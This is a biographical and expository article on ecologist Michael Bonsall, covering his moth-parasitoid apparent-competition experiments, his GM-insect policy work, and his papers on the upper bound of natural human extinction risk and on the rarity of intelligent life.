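# Michael Bonsall: mathematical biology, human extinction and the rarity of intelligent life

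## Training, population ecology and the link with the Future of Humanity Institute

Michael Bonsall is a population ecologist and Professor of Mathematical Biology at the University of Oxford. Population ecologists study why species grow or shrink in number and sometimes die out. Bonsall studies these questions mainly with mathematical models, which he fits to data from laboratory experiments or field observations.

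Readers outside ecology are more likely to come across Bonsall's name on three papers about extinction and intelligent life. He wrote them with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose doctorate he supervised, and two of them also with others from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on threats to human survival. A 2019 paper puts an upper limit on the yearly chance that natural causes wipe out humanity, one from 2021 argues that intelligent life is rare, and one from 2022 models how catastrophes affect evolution. Snyder-Beattie is first author on all three and Bonsall is last, a position that in biology usually goes to the head of the research group. Author order is weak evidence of who had which idea, so the papers are best read as joint work.

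### From a foundation course to Oxford

Bonsall did badly at school. He told Sarah Whitebloom, in *It's Biology's time now*, a profile for the university, that he loved maths and biology and drove his mother, a nurse, mad by bringing things home, but "didn't find school compelling". He considered joining the Royal Air Force, but instead took a foundation course to prepare for university and then a biology degree at Imperial College London. He chose Imperial because it had an option in insects, which by his account no other university offered.

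Bonsall stayed at Imperial for his PhD and two postdoctoral posts, then won a University Research Fellowship from the Royal Society, according to the Society's profile *Dr Michael Bonsall*. These fellowships pay early-career scientists to run their own research. He held the fellowship at Imperial too, as St Peter's College notes in *Professor Michael Bonsall*.

Bonsall moved to Oxford in 2005, according to his declaration of interests in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Genetically Modified Insects* (2015). The declaration also lists him as a professor from 2005, but this is probably his later title applied to the whole period. The Royal Society's profile, which mentions an event in 2013, still lists him as Reader in Zoology, the rank below professor, so he seems to have been promoted between 2013 and 2015. He has been a fellow of St Peter's College since 2005, for years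 as a tutor and now as a Senior Research Fellow.

At Oxford he leads the Mathematical Ecology Research Group, whose subjects besides ecology include stem cells, bipolar disorder and, according to the group's *Michael B Bonsall*, the evolution of parental care and cannibalism. "I like playing in other people's back yards," he told Whitebloom. Human extinction was another field outside his own, and he brought to it habits from his earlier work on insects that drive each other extinct.

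### Two moths and a wasp

Two species can harm each other without meeting or eating the same food if something else eats both. Alfred Lotka, one of the founders of mathematical ecology, saw this in fisheries in the 1920s. A rare fish living alone would be safe, because nobody could make a living by catching it. But if a common fish lives in the same water, the trawlers stay in business and keep catching the rare fish too. The American ecologist Robert Holt named the effect "apparent competition" in 1977, because the two species appear to be competing.

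Holt and Bonsall's (2017) review, *Apparent Competition*, sets out the simplest model. A prey species that is rare and has no enemies grows at rate r. If P enemies each attack it at rate a, its growth rate falls to r − aP, so it survives only while P stays below r/a. Suppose this limit is twenty enemies for one species and ten for another. If the first species supports a population of fifteen enemies, the second dies out, however much food it has.

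Theorists had worked this out long before anyone showed it in a controlled experiment over many generations, which Bonsall did at Imperial with the ecologist Michael Hassell. They used two moths that infest stored food, the Indian meal moth (*Plodia interpunctella*) and the Mediterranean flour moth (*Ephestia kuehniella*), and a parasitoid wasp, *Venturia canescens*, which lays its eggs inside the caterpillars of both. The growing wasp larvae kill the caterpillars.

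Each moth species persisted in cages where it lived with only the wasp. In other trials, the experimenters joined two cages, one for each moth, so that the wasp could move between them but the moths could not compete for food. Bonsall and Hassell reported in *Apparent competition structures ecological assemblages* (1997) that this three-species system was unstable and one moth species disappeared. Their companion paper, *Population dynamics of apparent competition in a host-parasitoid assemblage* (1998), reports that the flour moth died out in all eight replicates. Its numbers rose and fell in widening cycles until none were left, while the meal moth and the wasp either held steady or settled down after some fluctuation. Before the flour moth died out, the meal moth's presence harmed it, but it did not measurably harm the meal moth.

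The flour moth takes longer to develop, so its population grows more slowly, which means a lower r in the model. The model predicts that the species with the lower r/a will lose, and the flour moth did. But it also predicts that the winner will be the moth that can support more wasps, and the meal moth, which won, did not seem to do so. Holt and Bonsall attribute this mismatch to factors the simple equations leave out, such as the insects' life stages, the swings in their numbers and movement between the cages.

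Field studies have also given the result mixed support. Holt and Bonsall describe a study of leaf-mining insects on oak in which a change in the numbers of one species boosted the others, the opposite of apparent competition. A larger field experiment did support the theory. The cage experiments showed that a shared enemy can eliminate a species that would otherwise survive, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the species was lost in all eight cases.

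### Lifespan, modified mosquitoes and advice to regulators

Bonsall lists the evolution of longevity among his interests on his University of Oxford page, *Professor Michael Bonsall*. The bibliographic site Exaly lists his 2006 paper on the evolutionary consequences of growing old, his 2007 analysis of lifespan motivated by the Pacific rockfishes, and his 2014 model of genetic mosquito control, the area of his work that drew him into policy.

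There are two main ways to use a genetically modified insect against a pest. Population suppression means releasing large numbers of males that carry a lethal gene. They mate with wild females, the offspring die, and the population shrinks. Population replacement spreads a harmless or useful trait through the wild population, such as one that stops mosquitoes from carrying malaria. It may rely on a gene drive, which passes a gene to more than the usual half of the offspring. The outcome of either method depends on both inheritance and population numbers, which is why population ecology is relevant.

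Bonsall sat on the UK government's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment from 2007 to 2016. Between 2010 and 2014 he consulted for the World Health Organization and the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and this work led to a published framework for testing modified mosquitoes. He also consulted for the European Food Safety Authority from 2011 to 2015. In the second half of 2015 he was Specialist Adviser to the House of Lords committee for its inquiry into modified insects.

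The Lords committee bluntly criticised the European Union's rules, saying that regulators weighed only the risks of a modified organism, ignored its benefits and did not compare it with the insecticide it might replace. It called for a British field trial. In *GM insects*, Bonsall (2016) backed the report and wrote that the EU's rules were "stifling innovation", though he also called it "woefully misguided" to present modified insects as a panacea. His support warrants some caution because he had advised the inquiry and had declared research grants on insect pest control, and because the committee itself regretted that groups sceptical of genetic modification had sent it no written evidence.

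He later complained to Whitebloom that a single edited gene in a mosquito is very strictly regulated, while nothing stops people from releasing an entire foreign species as a pest control. His example was a weevil that the United States brought in to eat thistles and that has since got out of control.

### How the collaboration began

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, especially existential risks, which are dangers that could end human civilisation or the species. The institute closed in April 2024.

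Snyder-Beattie seems to have been the link between Bonsall and the Future of Humanity Institute. He had a master's degree in biomathematics and already worked at the institute, at one point as academic project manager for a joint project on systemic risk with the insurer Amlin, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He later became the institute's director of research, the title The Conversation gives him. From 2016 to 2019 he was also a doctoral student at Oxford under Bonsall and Doyne Farmer, according to the Mathematical Ecology Research Group's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of £20,000 to the university for the group's research and Snyder-Beattie's research costs, as part of its funding for biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens).

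Two medical doctors, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, also worked both in Bonsall's group and at the institute. Lewis, whose doctorate is in mathematical biology, became a doctoral scholar at the institute, apparently in October 2017 (the careers site The Org, *Gregory Lewis*). He describes himself as a member of Bonsall's group, working on its new project on existential risk (University of Oxford, *Gregory Lewis*). By the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic he was acting head of the institute's biosecurity research (80,000 Hours, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*). Nelson researched biosecurity at the institute while separately doing a doctorate in Bonsall's group (University of Oxford, *Showing articles associated with Cassidy Nelson*).

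Nelson belonged to both Bonsall's group and the institute by the second half of 2019 or soon after. *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, written after July 2019 by Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, lists her and Lewis under both, and Bonsall under his group alone. This suggests that Bonsall gave some of the institute's researchers a place in a biology department more than he joined the institute himself.

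Their shared research programme went beyond disease. The Mathematical Ecology Research Group's *Existential Risk, Biosecurity And Biotechnology* describes an attempt to use the stable features of ecosystems to narrow down which catastrophes are plausible, on the reasoning that the basic workings of ecosystems will stay the same even as biotechnology changes unpredictably. The group also wanted to study past biological disasters, such as the Black Death and the arrival of European diseases in the Americas, for hints about what future technology could cause. Another project modelled the origin of viruses. The remaining strand dealt with a bias in the historical record. That bias and a simple formula for survival recur throughout the papers on extinction and intelligence.

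### Constant rates and the bias of survivors

The formula assumes a *constant extinction rate*, meaning that a species has the same small chance, μ, of dying out every year. The species then survives one year with probability 1 − μ, and t years in a row with probability (1 − μ)^t. For small μ, this is very nearly e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718.

A species' long survival is evidence against a high extinction rate. A species with a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. If its yearly risk were one in 10,000, its chance of lasting 3,000 years would be 74%, about fifteen times as high.

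Under the same assumption, the average lifetime of a species is 1/μ, so μ can be estimated from how long species last. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, made such an estimate in a public question session with Snyder-Beattie two years before the doctorate began. Sandberg (2014) reasoned that a typical mammal species lasts a few million years, so its risk of extinction is on the order of one in a million per year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) is based on how long humans have lasted rather than on evidence from other animals.

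A constant extinction rate is a strong assumption, because it implies that a species that has survived for a million years is no more or less likely to die out next year than one that appeared yesterday. The population swings of Bonsall's own flour moths grew wider over time, so their risk of extinction grew too. A constant rate is far easier to defend for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on the state of a population.

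The other idea could undermine the whole inference from survival. An *observation selection effect* is a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone behind to examine the evidence. For example, anyone who traces their family tree will find that all their ancestors lived long enough to have a child. This doesn't show that childhood was safe in the Middle Ages, because the children who died young left no descendants to trace them.

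Humanity is in the same position towards its own past. Nobody can look back on a history in which humans died out 50,000 years ago, so anyone who checks the record will find unbroken survival, whether the risk was low or humans were lucky to survive a high one. Bonsall and Hassell could count the populations that disappeared because they observed their cages from outside. Humans have only one history and see it from the inside, so it is unclear how much of that fifteen-to-one advantage for the lower rate remains. A similar problem affects arguments about life on other planets, because the one planet whose history biologists know in detail had to be a planet on which biologists evolved.

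## 2019: how high the natural risk of human extinction could be

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so its extinction rate can't be measured directly. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked from how long humans have already survived. This method covers both known and unknown natural hazards, since our ancestors had to live through all of them. Another method is to list the natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and add up the chance that each one kills everybody, but those chances are very uncertain and the list would leave out undiscovered hazards.

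The idea goes back at least to *Will we cause our own extinction?*, a talk by their co-author Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord (2015) used the fossil record to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk and argued that human-made causes now produce at least ten times as much risk.

### Turning survival into a bound

At a constant extinction rate μ, a species has a chance of e^(−μt) of lasting t years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible rate with a baseline of one in 100 million a year, at which humans would almost certainly have lasted 200,000 years. A rate's relative likelihood, ℓ, is its chance of producing the survival record divided by the baseline's chance. The baseline's chance is so close to 1 that ℓ is practically e^(−μt). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the rate that corresponds to any chosen ℓ:

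μ = ln(1/ℓ) / t

The oldest securely modern human fossils, from Ethiopia, are about 195,000 years old, so the paper's main figures use t = 200,000 years. For ℓ = 0.1, the bound is ln(10)/200,000, or about 1.2 × 10^−5 a year (1 in 87,000). For ℓ = 10^−6, it is ln(10^6)/200,000, or about 6.9 × 10^−5 a year (1 in 14,000). Making ℓ 100,000 times smaller raises the bound only about sixfold because the bound depends on the logarithm of ℓ.

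An earlier starting date lowers the bound in proportion. A Moroccan fossil may date modern humans to 315,000 years ago, though some features of its skull are more primitive. The count could also start at the split from the Neanderthals or at the origin of the genus *Homo*. The table gives the bounds per year, with the risk per century in brackets.

| Start of the record | Years | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = one in a million |
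|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 (0.12%) | 1 in 14,000 (0.7%) |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.44%) |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.23%) |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

The figures for the genus are the most impressive but the least reliable. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, leaving only one today.

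All of these numbers are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower. IBTimes UK mistakenly reported 1 in 14,000 as the actual yearly chance of natural extinction.

A relative likelihood (ℓ) of 0.1 means that a species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long. It doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance that the true risk is higher. Calculating that chance would require a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the different rates before looking at the record.

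The two numbers do agree if the prior is uniform, giving equal weight to equal ranges of μ. The posterior density is then t·e^(−μt), and the probability that the rate exceeds some value m is e^(−mt), which is exactly the relative likelihood of m. But a uniform prior is an odd choice, because it makes a yearly risk between 1% and 2% ten thousand times as probable as one between one and two in a million. A prior spread evenly over the powers of ten from 10^−8 to 10^−2 instead gives a posterior probability of only about 0.6% that the rate exceeds 1 in 87,000.

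### Four ways for observers to arrive

This calculation ignores the observation selection effect, since only survivors can examine the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the ability to examine it, for example by dating fossils, "observerhood". To correct for the bias, they recalculated the likelihoods using only the histories in which a species reaches observerhood before it dies out. The result depends on how long a species takes to reach observerhood, which they modelled in four ways.

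The simplest treats observerhood as a single stroke of luck, such as a mutation that makes language possible, with the same small chance θ every year. The likelihood of μ becomes

e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))]

The bias is worst when observers are very slow to arrive. As θ approaches zero, 1 − e^(−θt) approaches θt, and the whole expression approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The factor 1 + μt makes high rates look more plausible, but the exponential shrinks much faster than this factor grows. The bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Both bounds change by less than a factor of two, even if observers would normally take 20 billion years to arrive.

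The correction stays surprisingly small, and an example shows why. If species typically died out after 1,000 years but took a million years on average to become observers, nearly all would die out first. The rare exceptions would be those that happened to become observers very early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. A species with a 200,000-year history can therefore still conclude that its extinction rate is probably not that high.

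In the second model, the yearly chance of observerhood rises over time, perhaps because populations grow and exchange more ideas. The third requires several steps in sequence. Both behave like the first as long as an early arrival remains possible, but increasing a parameter, k, makes the arrival time more predictable. The fourth model is the extreme case, in which observerhood always takes exactly τ years. The likelihood is then e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, only 5,000 years would count, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 would become roughly 1 in 2,200. If τ were the full 200,000 years, survival would provide no evidence.

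Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that no biological or cultural process takes such an exact amount of time. They imagine a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 and a fixed wait of 200,000 years before observers appear. The paper puts the odds of humans surviving that long at 1 in 200 million. The correct figure is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, so the error slightly understates their case. Anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that observers might have appeared early through similar luck. In the second model, a species with a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would expect a survival record as long as ours only if k were at least about 14. Observers would then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

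They cite the uneven spread of modern behaviour as evidence that the timetable was flexible. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This is suggestive but less convincing than the argument from luck, because making art is far less advanced than dating fossils, and the early African communities didn't develop science any sooner.

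### Is there an anthropic shadow?

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already raised the worry behind these models in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that Earth's long survival cannot show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers only live in places that escaped. They instead used the ages of planets to derive a limit of one such event per billion years. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them.

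Their main example is a giant eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Humans could be alive at the end of the period either because no eruption occurred (probability 0.5) or because one did and they survived it (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). An eruption therefore occurred in only one in eleven of the histories with survivors (0.05 / 0.55). Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as survivors would estimate from their past.

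Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is backwards. Survivors should expect to find an eruption one time in eleven if they already know that the true chance is one half. In reality, they know their past and are trying to work out the chance. Thomas compares them to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, while a dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. If he has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin. Likewise, once people know how many eruptions there were, knowing that none was fatal doesn't help them estimate how often eruptions happen.

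Thomas applies the same point to the 2019 models. They condition on humans having become observers before dying out, and then calculate how likely a 200,000-year record would be. But lasting long enough to become observers is evidence of a low extinction rate, and the models leave out that evidence. People know both that humans are still alive after t years and that they became observers within that time. The probability of both is F(t) × e^(−μt), where F(t) is the chance that a species that survives becomes observers within t years. F(t) doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so it cancels when one compares two extinction rates, leaving the original likelihood. This holds even if becoming observers takes a fixed 200,000 years.

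Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose own existence never depended on it. She could have found that humans had died out, so nobody would object if she took their survival as evidence that the risk was low. A human has the same facts and should draw the same conclusion.

The dispute is about what our existence is evidence for. In a universe with enough planets, some species would become observers at almost any extinction rate, so the existence of observers somewhere is weak evidence about the rate. It is therefore natural to take their existence for granted, as the 2019 correction does. Thomas relies on the more specific fact that this species on this planet survived. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the underlying rules, but that fact is part of what we know, and it is hard to see why anyone should ignore it.

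Two forum posts reach the same conclusion with different arguments. *Against Anthropic Shadow* replaces the fatal catastrophe with one that sometimes turns a planet's sky permanently green. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* uses the self-sampling assumption, a rule for reasoning as if one were a random member of all observers. Its example starts with two equally likely worlds, one with a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War and the other with a 90% chance. Survivors should then give the more dangerous world a probability of 1.1%.

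*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) still supports the older view, holding that life's progress from primitive to intelligent forms on Earth allows no meaningful conclusion about how probable that progress was. Yet it relies on an inference from survival when it sets the chance of total extinction at each stage to 10%, partly because life on Earth has come through several global catastrophes.

The 2019 bound needs no correction if Thomas is right. If he is wrong, the bound weakens by less than a factor of two in the simplest model, and it fails only if the arrival of observers was almost fixed in advance.

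### Checks against other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared the bound with evidence that depends much less on human survival. Their highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century. Both rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year, but the mammal rate is above the 1 in 870,000 bound from the genus *Homo*, so the comparison supports only the looser bounds. Humans may well be safer than a typical mammal because of their numbers, varied diet and worldwide range, but that is a separate argument.

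Evidence from other hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives, is similar. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted around 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If humans had survived a very dangerous past by luck, one would expect our 200,000 years to be unusually long for a hominin species, but they are not.

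Most natural disasters big enough to threaten the species also occur at rates far below the bound. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about every 6 million years. The vast outpourings of lava, called flood basalts, that geologists link to mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. Even counting 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, rather than the usual five, gives only one per 30 million years.

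One estimate puts supervolcano eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, or 5.9 × 10^−5 a year. That rate is below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound of 6.9 × 10^−5 a year, although they write that it is higher. It is well above their stricter bound of 1.2 × 10^−5. Their *Author Correction* (2019) amended only the list of funders, so this slip and the one about e^(−20) remain in the paper.

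The slip matters little, because at that frequency about twelve such eruptions happened during the lifetime of our species, and none wiped it out. The largest in the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, was once a leading candidate for an event that nearly caused human extinction. But people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no genetic sign of a population crash at the time. The apes are useful evidence because human observers would exist whether or not orangutans had survived. If humans had survived Toba only by luck, other species should have suffered badly.

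### Old hazards in a new world

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. If the rate varied, the formula limits its average over the whole record, and a danger that rose sharply in the past century would barely change a 200,000-year average.

This matters most for pandemics. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argued that the natural risk has changed over time and that selection biases distort the historical record, so the lack of huge pandemics in the past is weak evidence that they are rare. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, explains one mechanism from Manheim's work. For most of prehistory, a lethal disease could have wiped out one isolated group without spreading further or leaving an archaeological trace. Today the same disease could reach every continent, and a larger population has more contact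 with the wild animals that carry new pathogens, although modern medicine lowers the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If natural disease had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, their bounds would imply that modern conditions had multiplied the ancestral risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the most optimistic bound. Most of the danger would then be human-made. The arithmetic is right, but it classifies the risk without measuring its size. Estimating the size requires studying the diseases, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) do in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes. They report no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself, though it might contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

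Baum's broader complaint is that extinction is the wrong test. A solar storm like that of 1859 would have done our ancestors almost no harm, but it could now disable power grids and satellites. Stone Age survival is no evidence that modern civilisation could withstand one. This complaint fairly limits how people can use the bound, but it doesn't show that the bound on extinction is wrong. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the 1 in 870,000 figure together with Baum's caution, but they pick the most optimistic figure in the paper and omit its weak threshold of ℓ = 0.1.

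### Are human-made risks greater?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risks humans create are probably greater than natural ones. The survival record alone can't establish this. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, which is too short a time to prove that the risk is low, but a short record isn't evidence that the risk is high.

The paper's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the lower figure gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year. That is more than four times the most cautious upper bound on natural extinction risk and more than 250 times the most optimistic one.

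The one in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. Averaged over the 74 years from the first nuclear weapons to the paper, the risk from the crisis alone is about 1 in 220,000 a year. That is below the 1 in 87,000 bound and only about four times the 1 in 870,000 bound. The other years carried some risk too, so the true average is higher, but the comparison is much closer than the original calculation suggests.

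The paper's other example, a 1% chance of 20 degrees of warming, now looks outdated. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that climate scientists have since narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely without ruling them out.

The paper mentions biotechnology and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, only in passing as possible future dangers. Both are now prominent in the argument that human-made risks are greater. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* quotes Ord's estimates of the chance that a pandemic destroys humanity or its long-term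 potential within a century: 0.01% for a natural pandemic and 3% for an engineered one. The natural figure is about the same as the bound for all natural causes together based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, but there is no comparable survival record against which to check the 3%.

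## 2021: what the timing of evolution says about intelligent life elsewhere

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Bonsall and Eric Drexler, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, use the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves. They conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and that humans may be alone in the observable universe.

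Like the 2019 paper, this one assumes constant rates and corrects for the observation selection effect. The correction usually made little difference in the 2019 paper, but the whole conclusion of the 2021 paper depends on it.

### Carter's coincidence

Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth. In about another billion, the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out how odd it is that intelligence took about as long to evolve as the Sun's lifetime allowed. Nuclear physics sets the lifetime of a star, while mutation and selection set the pace of evolution, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

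If intelligence normally took far less time to evolve than a star lasts, it should have appeared while Earth was young. Carter thought it very unlikely that the time evolution needs and the lifetime of a star would match by chance, so he concluded that evolution normally needs far longer. On this view, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do are likely to produce it late, so their inhabitants will notice the same coincidence.

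Carter explained the slowness with critical steps, evolutionary transitions that would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he called them "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose intelligence needs n of these steps, in order, on a planet that stays habitable for L years. On the rare planets where all n happen in time, their dates are spread like n dates picked at random from the habitable period and sorted. They divide the period into n + 1 gaps averaging L/(n + 1) years, and the last gap is the time left after intelligence appears.

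If Earth stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total and one billion remain, n + 1 is about 5, which suggests four critical steps. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's full ten billion years, so he estimated only one or two. The method gives only a rough count, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which even twelve steps fit the evidence.

These figures also explain why Bonsall told Whitebloom that "we are four fifths of the way through the lifetime of the sun". The Sun is a little under halfway through its life, but Earth is almost exactly four fifths of the way through its habitable period (4.2 of 5.2 billion years).

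The gaps between steps have the same average length however hard each step is. The economist Robin Hanson noticed this in 1998, according to *New Hard Steps Results*. A step that normally takes a trillion years and one that normally takes a thousand trillion would leave similar gaps in the fossil record, because both had to happen unusually early for observers to exist.

### Four transitions and their dates

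Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four steps and estimated how hard each one was: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including all plants and animals), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were.

In their main calculations, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion and sexual reproduction 1.2 billion, while intelligence arrived roughly now. Each transition becomes possible only after the previous one and then has a constant chance of happening. If transition i has an expected waiting time of β_i and actually took t_i, the likelihood of the dates is the product of one term per transition:

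(1/β_i) × e^(−t_i/β_i)

Observers can only find that every step happened in time. To correct for this, the paper divides the product by the probability that all n steps fit within L.

A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior for each β. Since nobody knows even roughly how long these transitions should take, the paper uses a log-uniform prior, which gives every power of ten the same weight. It runs from 10^−14 billion years, or about five minutes, to 10^10 billion years. The lower limit is unrealistically short, but it has little effect because the dates rule out such fast evolution. The upper limit has a large effect on the results.

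### Why the dates allow almost impossible steps

Suppose that all the steps have the same expected time β and that β becomes enormous. Each e^(−t/β) approaches 1, so the product approaches 1/β^n. The chance that all n steps fit within L approaches L^n/(n!β^n), where n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. Dividing the first by the second cancels β and leaves

n!/L^n

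The likelihood therefore levels off instead of falling to zero. Given that someone exists to examine the fossils, an average step time of a trillion years predicts their dates as well as one of a trillion trillion years.

In the three-step case, the transitions are life, eukaryotes and intelligence. With times in billions of years, the limiting likelihood is 6/5.2³, or about 0.043. If each transition's expected time equals the time it took on Earth (0.4, 2.0 and 1.8), the likelihood is about 0.048, only 13% higher. If each expected time were 0.1 billion years, the likelihood would be about 6 × 10^−16. The dates are therefore overwhelming evidence against very fast transitions, but they barely help distinguish fairly slow transitions from almost impossible ones.

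The table shows the probability assigned to rates that would give an Earth-like planet a reasonable chance of producing intelligent life before it becomes uninhabitable.

| Transitions included | Prior weight on a chance above 1% | Posterior weight on a chance above 1% | Posterior weight on a chance above 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 0.42 | 0.026 | 0.68 |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 0.27 | 0.0022 | 0.30 |
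| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. In the three-step case, 70% of the posterior weight is on chances so small that humans would probably be alone in it even if every star had a planet like Earth.

### How far the prior decides

Much of the pessimism in these figures comes from the prior. Given the dates, the plausible timescales for each transition span roughly one power of ten around the time it took, plus nine more between ten billion years and the prior's upper limit. The favourable range is about a tenth of the total for each transition, or about a thousandth for three, which is close to the paper's 0.0022. A higher upper limit would make intelligence look even rarer without any new evidence.

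Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by lowering the limit. In the three-step case, a maximum expected time of about 40 billion years puts 10% of the weight on intelligence having a better than 10% chance of evolving. A maximum of about 6 billion years, only slightly longer than Earth's habitable period, raises that weight to 50%. They consider such limits unrealistically low.

Their reason is that some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many parts. A chain of 300 amino acids could fold in more than 10^285 ways, and a blind search through them would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has favoured chains that are guided towards the right shape. Before life began, there was no evolution to favour such chains. This example shows that enormous waiting times are possible, but not that any of the four transitions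 needed a blind search.

The result also depends on the dates assumed. In a model with two steps, the origins of life and of eukaryotes, fixed dates give a 4% posterior probability that the chance of completing both is better than 1%. That rises to 16% if life could have taken anywhere from no time to 900 million years to appear, and eukaryotes another 800 million to 2.8 billion years. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) call humanity's late arrival weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly, which is fairer than the impression given by the tiny posterior probabilities.

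### Did life have to wait for oxygen?

Carter inferred critical steps partly because he could think of no reason why intelligent life would have taken so long to evolve if its evolution were easy. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that it evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for it. The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. They estimate that humans need at least 53% of today's level, which the atmosphere reached permanently only about 400 million years ago. Eukaryotes and animals need much less, but even they probably could not have survived until about 2.2 billion years ago.

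Mills and colleagues also question whether the transitions happened only once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, repeating the event that gave plants their chloroplasts over a billion years earlier. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, the origin of chloroplasts would look unique. In other cases, the first organisms to make a transition may have prevented others from repeating it by taking all the available space or changing the environment.

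The 2021 paper had already tested a version of its model with an oxygen delay, in which one transition could not happen until oxygen levels were high and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. Fast rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the probability weight stayed on chances below one in a trillion. This answers only part of the objection, because no version of the model rules out very slow rates. The variant shows that hard steps are compatible with an oxygen delay, whereas Mills and colleagues argue that hard steps are unnecessary, without claiming to have disproved them.

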